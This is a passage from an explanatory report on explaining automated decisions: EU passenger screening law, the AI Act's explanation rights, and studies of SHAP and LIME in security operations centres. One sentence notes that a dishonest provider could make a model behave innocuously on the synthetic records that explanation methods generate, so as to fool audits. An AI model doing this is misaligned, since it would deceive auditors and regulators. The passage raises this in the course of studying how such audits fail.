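The unit screens everyone on a flight before departure or arrival, whether or not anything suggests that a passenger is dangerous. Part of the screening compares passenger records with databases. The unit may use only databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert, according to the Court's press release, which IEU Monitoring reproduces. A database match is fairly easy to explain because it points to a particular entry, and the usual mistake is confusing two people with similar names.

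The other part compares each record with criteria that the unit has set in advance to find people the police do not yet know about. Thönnes (2021) describes the purpose of these criteria as extrapolating suspicious patterns from the way people fly. The directive requires the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and forbids basing them on race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and several other characteristics.

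Real criteria are secret, so the following rule is invented. The unit flags anyone who scores at least 6.

| Feature of the booking | Points |
|---|---|
| One-way ticket | 2 |
| Booked less than 72 hours before departure | 2 |
| Paid in cash | 3 |
| No checked baggage | 1 |
| Same trip made at least five times in two years | −3 |

A woman who pays cash for a one-way ticket two days before departure and checks in a suitcase scores 7. If she makes the trip regularly, she scores 4 and the computer does not flag her. The last row reflects the judgment's requirement that criteria take account of circumstances both for and against a passenger.

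An officer has to review every match by hand before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% after review. Officers therefore dismissed about 4.4 matches for each one they confirmed. The Court gave a slightly worse figure for 2018 and 2019, when at least five out of six people identified were wrong matches, or at least five for each confirmed match. At the Commission's rates, a plane with 180 passengers would produce about one match, and about one such flight in five would produce a match that survived review.

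These figures show that the officers do not simply accept the computer's matches. They do not show whether the officers dismissed the right people, because a confirmed match is only a reason for further checks and nobody routinely investigates the passengers they dismissed. They also do not show what explanations contribute, because there is no comparison with officers who saw matches without reasons. The Court accepted that so many false matches limit the system's usefulness, but did not think they made it unsuitable. An essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) objects that the Court never said how many false matches would make it unsuitable.

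### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

Before the judgment, Thönnes noted that researchers and policy writers generally expected self-learning algorithms to produce the criteria. The Court ruled out much of this by reading "pre-determined" literally. The unit may not use machine learning that is "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", the criteria or their weights.

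The invented rule illustrates the Court's concern. A man books a one-way ticket the day before departure, pays by card and checks in no baggage. In April he scores 5 and boards without a check. Suppose the system learns from a few confirmed matches and raises the weight for having no checked baggage from 1 to 2. In May the same booking scores 6 and produces a match. No official has decided that checking in no baggage is more suspicious than it was in April, or considered whether the change mainly affects people of a particular origin. Anyone explaining the match later also has to know which version of the rule was running that day.

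Keeping a copy of every version would solve the last of these problems, but the Court had a second objection. It said that AI technology is opaque, so it may be impossible to understand why a program produced a particular match. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* also discusses this passage. Without that understanding, the officer has little basis for reviewing the match. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, because she cannot show that a result was discriminatory if nobody can say what produced it.

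Lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion reaches. According to another Verfassungsblog (2023) essay, the passage is ambiguous and may permit machine learning to set criteria under very strict conditions. For example, a unit could let an algorithm search past cases for patterns, have officials examine each proposed rule, and then use the approved rules, which the algorithm could not change on its own. A large neural network whose weights stay fixed after training is a harder case. It does not modify itself, so the wording about self-learning does not cover it, but it is just as opaque as a network that does. The Court's reasoning about remedies seems to count against allowing it. According to a third Verfassungsblog contribution, the scope of the exclusion is also debatable, but the Court clearly requires meaningful human intervention.

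A unit that wanted to keep such a network might offer SHAP values with each match, but this would probably not meet the Court's concern. As the credit cases showed, the values depend on the reference group, and an auditor cannot rule out discrimination by reading them. A list of points like the invented one above has neither problem, as long as it is the rule the computer actually applies.

### What reviewers, passengers and courts must be able to learn

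Under the judgment, different people have access to different amounts of information. Member states must give officers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must document its processing so that its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can check that it is lawful. When an officer's conclusion differs from the computer's result, the authorities must give preference to the officer's conclusion. They may not take a decision that seriously affects someone based on the automated result alone.

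A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court with knowledge of the "relevant facts" (the judgment, as quoted by Verfassungsblog). But the Court added that she need not be told the actual criteria while the matter is still with the authorities. An official could tell the woman in the example that the unit scores combinations of booking details and that an officer then reviews the result, without mentioning cash or 72 hours.

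If the passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. She must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to state security. This is a stronger guarantee than CK received in the credit case, where the Court left an authority or a judge to balance CK's interests against a trade secret. However, the passenger gets this access only after starting proceedings, which she must do with much less information.

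A passenger also has to know that there is something to challenge. If the police question her at the gate, she may think it was a random check. According to Verfassungsblog, the judgment implies that authorities must notify people about confirmed matches, but neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require this.

### What the AI Act adds for deployers and reviewers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that concern individuals, including profiling people in criminal investigations and assessing the security risk posed by someone who wants to enter a member state. Much of the software used at borders could therefore fall under Annex III.

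Article 13 sets out what the provider, the company or authority that develops a system, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not oblige a provider to build in LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. For a passenger information unit, a statement that officers dismiss five matches out of six might be more useful than an attribution, because an officer can use it to judge how much weight a match deserves before she looks at anything else.

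Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Giving them a button to override a match does not ensure that they recognise which matches to override. Experiments with professional reviewers give a better idea of whether they do.

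Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration and border control if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A unit's response to the Court's judgment could also take it outside the Act. The Act's introductory recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If a unit responds by having officials write a short list of points, it may not be using an "AI system", and then none of these articles would apply. Its passengers would have to rely on the PNR judgment. A unit that used machine learning to find its rules, with officials approving them, would be more likely to fall under both the Act and the judgment.

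### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives a right to the affected person, and it is the deployer who owes the explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a page run by the European Commission, reproduces the text as it stood after the amendments of July 2026. The right arises when:

- the deployer takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III;
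- the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similarly significant degree; and
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If border guards refuse a traveller entry after a risk assessment, they might have to tell him that a system rated him as high risk, that an officer then compared his documents with his stated destination, and that the officer refused entry because the hotel had no booking in his name. The wording does not clearly entitle him to know how the system calculated the rating. BEUC wants deployers also to disclose the specific data used and how the system got from the data to the outcome.

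Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can apply even when the system plays a small part in the decision. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of a public body that uses an algorithm to select possible fraud cases for officials to investigate. The GDPR right often doesn't cover this use because people make the final decision, but Article 86 can. Passenger screening is similar because a system selects passengers for officials to check, and the officials make the final decision.

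The right in Article 86 applies to the Annex III systems for biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It excludes the annex's second point, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity. It also doesn't cover systems outside the annex, so if a malware filter blocks a supplier's invoice, the supplier cannot normally invoke the right.

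AlgoSoc warns about another loophole, under which a system in a listed area does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. An operator could describe its screening software as preparatory and deny that it owes anyone an explanation. This argument should fail for most passenger screening, since the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

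Two other exceptions are likely to matter more in policing. The right does not apply where EU or national law excludes or restricts it, so a legislature can shield police methods. It also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC takes this to mean that a person who can obtain an explanation under the GDPR must rely on the GDPR.

Finally, the Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. A traveller therefore has no claim under Article 86 if an intelligence service uses a screening program only to protect national security, but the Act does cover the same program when the police use it to look for drug smugglers. Much depends on the purpose the authority gives, which the traveller may not be able to check.

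### Whether Article 86 already applies

The EU postponed its main rules on high-risk AI shortly before they were due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex III systems, it moved the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This change covers Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

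Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions that do not include Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, also says that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from that date. On the wording, therefore, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026.

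| Duty | Owed by and to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the system (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | 2 August 2026 |

The last date is open to a serious objection. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed Article 6, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the postponed sections include the classification rules. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system will legally be high-risk before December 2027, so the right will not apply to any system until then. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) may seem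 to support this, since it says broadly that "the rules on high-risk AI systems" have moved to that date.

Article 86 has probably applied since August. It identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which anyone can consult before Article 6 applies. The legislature listed what it wanted to postpone, and its reasons, such as missing technical standards, have little to do with whether an authority can explain a decision. The Commission's sentence is a summary for the public and does not mention Article 86. But A&amp;O Shearman and the Future of Privacy Forum do not mention it either, and the official page with the article's text gives no starting date. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a deployer that refuses a request for an explanation has an arguable defence.

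Article 111(2) of the Act gives a grace period to high-risk systems that were in use before the cut-off date, as long as their design isn't significantly changed. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amending regulation describes this period mainly as a concession to manufacturers, who may go on selling an unchanged model. But the police could argue that it also frees them from explaining decisions made with an existing system, which would leave Article 86 with little practical effect at borders for years.

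Even someone with a valid claim would have trouble using it at present. The deployer's duty under the Act to tell people that a high-risk system was involved has been postponed, so a traveller has to suspect that one was used and ask. The authority using the system may have to explain it before the provider has to supply the information in Article 13. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its overview, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise the Act.

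### How US rules compare

US federal rules emphasize testing and appeal more than explanation. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, but not to AI in national security systems. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, and train the staff who operate them. Where appropriate, affected people must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum has no equivalent of Article 86 of the EU AI Act, so a person may have to appeal without knowing what the system contributed to the decision.

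Military rules focus on the people who use a system. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear feedback on the weapon's status. This resembles Articles 13 and 14 more than Article 86, because the information goes to the operator and nobody outside the armed forces has a right to it.

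### Secrecy and disclosure

Authorities have a good reason for keeping some of their criteria secret. If the woman who scored 7 in the invented example were a smuggler and knew the rule, she could lower her score to 4 by paying by card, or to 5 by booking a day earlier, and still smuggle. A credit applicant who learns that her late payments count against her can start paying on time, which makes her a better risk for the lender. In screening, most features are only signs of what the police are looking for, and people can easily change them. Lenders can offer a counterfactual explanation as helpful advice, but here it would be an instruction for avoiding the check.

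One option is to show the criteria to someone who can be trusted to keep them secret. A supervisory authority can test them on past records to see whom they select, and a judge can examine them in a closed hearing. The PNR judgment allows for this because the exception for state security restricts disclosure to the passenger but not to the court. A reviewer with security clearance can also detect discrimination more easily than a passenger can, because it usually shows up only across many cases.

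But a closed hearing is poorly suited to correcting mistakes about one person. Suppose the woman paid in cash because a thief had taken her bank card the day before. She doesn't know that paying in cash mattered, so she has no reason to mention the theft, and the judge doesn't learn of it. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2013, after the United Kingdom had refused entry to a man known as ZZ on security grounds. It held that he must be told at least the essence of the grounds against him, in a way that takes account of the need to keep the evidence confidential.

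The other reply is to give reasons without thresholds or weights. The unit could tell the woman that it selected her because of how and when she had paid for her ticket, and that an officer found no earlier trips that would explain it. She could then produce the police report about the stolen card, but she would not learn that the limit is 72 hours or that cash is worth three points.

Even such a reason can help a smuggler, who will use a card next time after hearing that payment matters, whatever its exact weight. The case for withholding a feature is therefore strongest when it is easy to change and weaker when it is hard to change, like the route or a long travel history. An authority could disclose the easily changed features only to the court and the others to the passenger, although in this example it would be withholding the one fact that she could have explained.

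Secrecy also protects less than it may seem to. A group can send several people on harmless trips, note which of them the police stop, and choose someone who was never stopped to carry out the crime. Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss made this argument about passenger profiling in the United States in 2002. Such probing works best against rules that stay the same for a long time, so the Court's exclusion of self-learning systems, whose rules could keep changing, makes it easier. Officials can make it harder by revising the criteria often, as the Court already expects them to, and by adding random checks, which reveal nothing about the criteria.

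Much of the information that passengers and the public need would not help anyone evade a check. A screening unit can publish the number of matches its officers dismiss, the categories of data it uses and the results of tests for discrimination. If a passenger has been mistakenly matched to a database record for someone with a similar name, the unit can often tell her so and correct the record without revealing any of its screening criteria.

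## Malware and intrusion alerts: what explanations give security analysts

A company doesn't need to keep detection criteria secret from its own security analysts. They can open the suspicious file and search the logs, so they know far more about a case than a passenger whom the police stop at a gate. They want explanations because their work calls for them, not because they have a legal right to them. An analyst in a security operations center (SOC) often has to write down why an alert does or does not show a real attack, for the next shift, an incident report or a customer. A score alone can help the analyst decide, but it doesn't provide reasons to include in that record.

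Older detectors rarely caused this problem. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov give the example of a rule for Suricata, a widely used detection program, that raises an alert when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. Anyone who reads the rule knows what triggered the alert. They also trained a neural network to detect this kind of scanning, and its output was a number between 0 and 1.

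### The deployment at Sandia

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tried to fill this gap in a working SOC. Their 2022 case study, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, describes a tool they added to a classifier that labelled PDF files and macros malicious, benign or uncertain. The tool used a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees to show the ten features that had contributed most to each result. Red bars pointed right for features that counted towards "malicious", and green bars pointed left for those that counted towards "benign".

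Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. To avoid interrupting them, the researchers recorded clicks and page views in the background for 36 days before the new tool arrived and 43 days after. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. The SOC already had an older, less organised explanation tool, so the study compares two explanation tools rather than testing explanations against none.

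| | Older tool | New SHAP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted alerts | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation opened | 2 | 2 |
| Average time open, where someone read the explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |
| Analyst disagreed with a definite label | 0 of 9 | 1 of 7 |

The new tool made no visible difference to how often analysts looked at explanations, but the sample is too small to show much. Analysts opened explanations in two of eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. If the new tool had doubled the rate from 22% to 44%, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer openings in eight cases. One investigation that stayed open for nearly a day accounts for almost all of the rise in handling time.

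Nyre-Yu and colleagues also conclude that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but their data are not sufficient to establish this. Analysts disagreed with the classifier only once, over a file it had labelled benign. That investigation had not yet closed, and nobody had opened the explanation. Any attacks that analysts wrongly dismissed would be among the 2,817 alerts they did not promote, which the published analysis leaves out. The researchers had hoped to measure trust with a 16-question survey, but only one of the eleven analysts completed it.

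### Why analysts ignored the tool and maintainers wanted it

The study is most useful for explaining why the analysts ignored the tool. The classifier's label appeared on their main dashboard, but the explanation was in a separate program, inside a menu they had to expand. Some analysts also said they didn't use the tool because they couldn't attend the researchers' one-day training session.

Better placement might have solved that problem, but the explanations also didn't suit the analysts' task. Other software had already blocked the easily recognised malware, so the analysts received the hard cases, for which accurate detectors often gave conflicting results. Studying how one detector had reached its result was a slow way to find out whether a file was dangerous. The analysts could instead examine the file itself or use data displays that they had helped their colleagues design.

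The features were also hard to interpret. An analyst might read that "pdf text keyword view" counted towards "malicious" without knowing what it measured or where in the PDF to look. To find out, the analyst had to leave the tool and open the file, which they could have done without the tool's explanation.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed the three people who maintained the classifier. These maintainers found its mistakes, worked out the correct labels, and decided which files to add to the training data. They had a reason to ask how the model worked because they could change it. They wanted to see which features mattered across all files, find similar examples, and judge whether the model needed new features.

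They also thought the tool left out too much. It did not show the classifier's confidence, and it showed only ten of the model's hundreds of features. Suppose the ten largest attributions together add 0.40 to a file's score and the remaining features subtract 0.45. The chart could then show mostly red bars for a file that scored below average. The maintainers suggested showing the totals in each direction, which would reveal this.

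The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers treat this agreement as independent confirmation, a file the model mislabelled can enter the next training set with the same wrong label.

### Evidence about the attack and explanations of the model

Interviews at other organisations also suggest that feature attributions suit analysts poorly. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24, from junior analysts who sort incoming alerts to specialists who hunt for hidden attackers. Interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions in live work. They wanted signs of a known attack, such as a domain from an earlier phishing campaign, and a recommended next step.

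Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed login under the username "admin". A feature attribution would highlight words in the log such as "failed password" and "invalid user". They recommend instead telling the analyst that login attempts on several machines had come from the same address, that this machine has no user called "admin", and that the attempts resemble a known campaign.

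These facts help the analyst judge whether the login is an attack, but the model may not have used any of them. A program could look them up after the model has scored the login using other information. The facts would then be good evidence about the login but an unfaithful explanation of the score. That may not matter to an analyst who wants to stop an intruder, but a maintainer who relied on them to repair the model would look for the fault in the wrong place.

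Participants said they would accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that information that was 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. Rastogi and colleagues do not report how many participants would accept less accurate outputs, and they did not observe anyone doing so. Analysts who do may rely too heavily on the AI and dismiss a real attack.

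The same paper describes a pilot in which analysts reviewed ten alerts. With explanations adapted to each analyst's role, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations. The paper does not state how many people took part. Matching the model's confidence is a doubtful goal, because an analyst who does so will trust the model highly whenever it is confident, even when it is wrong.

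Eriksson and Grov found somewhat more interest in attributions. They showed ten SOC staff a machine-learning alert with the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest. One participant said the methods pointed to values "I never would have thought of checking" and could speed up the work. But as a group, the participants did not think the alerts explained enough to support a decision, or that they saved time compared with alerts from written rules. Many wanted to understand the model as a whole, which the researchers had expected only data scientists to want.

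### How well analysts explain their own decisions

Analysts who ask a model for reasons may not be able to give good reasons for their own decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* with 12 full-time analysts at one security operations center (SOC) in the German-speaking region of Europe. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six real alarms from that SOC true or false and write down why. They had their usual tools but no AI.

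The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%). They wrote explanations for 57 of those decisions, but only 22 (39%) gave the actual cause.

| Alarm | Right decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
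| Windows connection check (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script (real) | 10 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 23, one more than the total in the paper, but this does not affect the result. Three reviewers accepted an explanation if it showed an understanding of the alarm or would have been useful to another analyst. They rejected answers that repeated the alarm's name or would fit any alarm, such as "this is suspicious".

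The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because an analyst who called all six alarms false would have scored 67%. One of the answers is also debatable, because Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows connection check as a false alarm but call it a true alarm in a footnote, where they write that this machine should never have produced such traffic. The low rate of correct explanations may partly reflect the limit of about five minutes per alarm, or a lack of practice in writing reasons. The researchers do not claim that their results apply to other SOCs.

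It is fair to demand more from a machine, even though analysts themselves name the cause less than half the time. The SOC needs good explanations whoever writes them, because a colleague who takes over an incident has to know what happened. Analysts can also answer follow-up questions, and their mistakes are likely to vary from one person to the next, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of alerts.

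The reviewers' criterion, that an explanation should help another analyst find out what caused the alert, is a better standard for machines than the 39%. A SHAP list would often fail this test. For the vulnerability scan, it might attribute a high score to the number of connections and ports, but a real attacker's scan would have the same features. An analyst can tell the two apart by checking the equipment database, which identifies the machine as the company's own scanner.

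The analysts had access to that database. Several later complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the database or the logs. They needed help finding it quickly, and a program can provide that without explaining any model. Faithful attributions are necessary for a different purpose, checking whether the detector works as it should.

### When SHAP and LIME disagree

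Anyone using attributions for that purpose has to choose between methods. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a neural network that classified Python files by whether they implemented machine learning. It was meant to show analysts which parts of a program might need extra testing. The team highlighted the words that had influenced each result, once with SHAP and once with LIME, because they hoped two methods would be more robust than one.

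In some files, SHAP marked certain words as strong support for the model's result while LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it. This confused the people who tried the tool. Suh and colleagues had not yet done a formal evaluation, so they could not report how often this happened or whether it led to worse decisions.

Neither method needs to contain an error for this to happen. Suppose an invented email filter gives these scores:

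| Sender | Mentions an invoice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No | 0.35 |
| Unknown | Yes | 0.85 |
| Known supplier | No | 0.35 |
| Known supplier | Yes | 0.05 |

An invoice is suspicious from a stranger but routine from a supplier. An email that mentions an invoice and comes from a known supplier therefore scores only 0.05. SHAP's reference point here is an email from an unknown sender that doesn't mention an invoice. Adding the word "invoice" raises the score by 0.50 if it is added before the sender is changed to the known supplier, and lowers it by 0.30 if it is added after. SHAP averages the two changes, so the word's attribution is +0.10.

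If LIME gives copies with one change a weight of ¼ and the copy with both changes a weight of 1/16, its coefficient for "invoice" is −0.14. SHAP therefore counts the word towards an attack and LIME counts it against one. Both numbers follow correctly from the same four scores. They differ because LIME's mostly reflects the effect of removing the word from this email, while SHAP's gives equal weight to the word's effect in an email from a stranger.

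An analyst who sees only the highlighted word cannot know this. The conflict between the two methods is visible only when both are shown, and even then it isn't resolved. The direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend avoids the problem by showing that this email would score 0.35 instead of 0.05 without the word.

Explanation methods disagree about network intrusions as well as source code. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the inputs of one neural network trained on a standard set of network attacks. The correlation between the rankings was −0.137, so a feature's position in one gave almost no indication of its position in the other. Two other methods agreed closely on three of the four datasets, with correlations above 0.9, but this does not prove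 that they were accurate, since both explained the same network and used the same rule for choosing the reference point.

### Testing faithfulness by replacing inputs

Researchers in network security also check attributions by altering inputs and measuring how the output changes. An invented login detector shows how they turn the results into a single score:

| Input replaced with a neutral value | Attribution | Fall in the score |
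|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed logins | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Foreign address | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Connection at night | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The attribution is about right for the failed logins, much too high for the foreign address, and too low for the time of day. The correlation between the two columns is 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. In practice, the tester replaces many random groups of inputs and compares each group's total attribution with the fall in the score. The correlation does not show whether the attributions are the right size. Falls of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 would give a correlation of 1, even though the attributions would be ten times too large.

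Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, applied this test to real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and it classified more than 99% of 4,000 test cases correctly. They tested four explanation methods on 2,000 alerts. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares the activity inside a network with its activity for a reference input and traces the difference back to the inputs.

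| Method | Correlation with change in output | Monotonicity | Match with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients came last on correlation but second on monotonicity, which measures whether the output rises as the tester adds inputs in order of importance. Shanklin and colleagues found something similar in credit, where two sound tests could rank the same pair of explanations differently.

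The last column measures how well the explanations agree with experts' judgment, not how faithful they are to the network. The university's analysts had named five features they considered important, and Kalakoti and colleagues counted how many appeared near the top of each explanation. For DeepLIFT, the average was about 3.4 of the five. This agreement shows only that the explanations are plausible to experts, although Kalakoti and colleagues regard it as validation of the methods. If the network had relied on a coincidental pattern in the data, a faithful explanation would have shown that pattern and scored badly.

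### Tests on traffic that cannot exist

Replacing inputs can also create records that no real connection could produce. For example, a record might list a connection's smallest, average and largest packets as 60, 500 and 1,500 bytes. If a tester replaces the largest size with a typical value of 400, the largest packet becomes smaller than the average one. The model will still score this record, but the score does not show how the model treats real traffic.

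LIME and SHAP also create such records, because they too work by altering inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore wrote rules that valid records must obey. For example, durations cannot be negative, and TCP-only markers must be zero for traffic that uses another protocol. They prove that a method that runs models only on valid records will give the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on all valid records. Without that restriction, the explanations can differ because the models score impossible traffic differently. A dishonest provider could exploit this by making a model give innocuous outputs on the artificial records that an explanation method creates.

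The researchers modified four explanation methods to account for the rules and compared them with the standard versions on four public datasets. Their version of LIME draws discrete values, such as the protocol, from real records, varies the other inputs, and then repairs any value that breaks a rule.

Standard LIME had seemed perfectly repeatable in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, because repeated runs named the same top features every time. With the new version, the average overlap in those six cases was only 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. The faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

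This does not show that the new explanations are worse. The researchers changed how LIME draws its samples when they added the repairs, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The faithfulness test also replaced top-ranked inputs with average values, and the researchers have not yet measured how often those replacements broke the rules. A negative score may therefore come from a bad explanation or from the test itself. Even a record that satisfies every written rule can be one that real traffic would never produce.

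The study shows that a good result can depend on details an analyst never sees. In its standard versions, SHAP had the highest average faithfulness for neural networks, at 0.63, ahead of DeepLIFT at 0.51, although DeepLIFT had clearly done best in Tallinn. A SOC therefore has to test the methods on its own model and traffic, with replacement values that could occur on its network, rather than choose one from a published ranking.

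Computing time is a smaller obstacle for alerts. The rule-based version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, so explaining them all would take less than two hours. Explaining every connection on a network would take much longer, and computing time varies greatly between models. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), computing SHAP values for 5,000 records took 701 seconds with one kind of tree-based model and 1.5 seconds with another.

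### Shortcuts that developers found

The strongest evidence for explanations in network security comes from developers examining whole models. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced a tool called Trustee in *AI/ML for Network Security* and used it on several published traffic classifiers. Some of these had earned excellent scores by using shortcuts, patterns that identify the right answer in a particular dataset but have nothing to do with the task.

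Trustee builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, that imitates the original model. It runs the model on many records and trains the tree to give the same outputs, including the wrong ones. It then focuses the training on records where the tree and the model still differ, and finally cuts the tree down to the branches that account for most decisions. A developer can read the tree and check how often it agrees with the model.

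One of the published models was a neural network built to distinguish traffic in a virtual private network (VPN), which sends data through an encrypted tunnel, from ordinary traffic. The network received the first 784 bytes of each recording. A recording begins with headers that describe the file and the connection, followed by the contents of the traffic. The tree reproduced the network's decisions using only a few bytes in these headers.

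The cause was how the dataset's creators had recorded the traffic. The ordinary recordings included the header that Ethernet, the usual standard for wired networks, adds to each packet. The VPN recordings did not, so the remaining bytes in each packet were in different positions. The neural network could distinguish the two groups by recording format without learning anything about VPN traffic. It would do well on test recordings from the same dataset, but the clue would be absent at a company that records all its traffic in one format.

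A readable account of the model exposed this fault, which high accuracy had hidden. Like the students who noticed the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, the developers had time to judge a whole model. They also had to know what the bytes meant. Most analysts would have learned nothing from a list of byte numbers, and an analyst with one alert to resolve could not have compared hundreds of recordings. The maintainers at Sandia wanted a similar view of the whole model, showing which features mattered across all files.

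Feature attributions can raise a similar suspicion. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a user who saw the highlighted code asked whether the model should really be using words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python programs. To find out whether the model had learned a shortcut, a developer would have to change those words in files that do the same job and see whether the model's output changed. The tree that Trustee produces needs a similar check, because it only imitates the model and may differ from it on new traffic.

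Some faults in a dataset do not show up in any explanation of the model. Tolay found that 55% of the valid records in a large public collection of attacks on internet-connected devices were exact duplicates. If a developer splits such a collection at random into training and test sets, many test records will also be in the training set. A model can then score well by memorising them, and its explanations may still name sensible features. The developer has to find the duplicates by comparing the records themselves, as Tolay did before training any model.

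## Phishing and payment fraud: experiments with professional reviewers

The Sandia study could not show how many attacks the analysts missed. Counting missed attacks requires knowing the right answer for every case. Testing whether explanations make a difference also requires comparing reviewers who see the AI's advice and an explanation with reviewers who see the same advice alone. Experiments with professionals who review suspicious emails and card payments have met these two conditions to different degrees.

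### Microsoft's phishing trial

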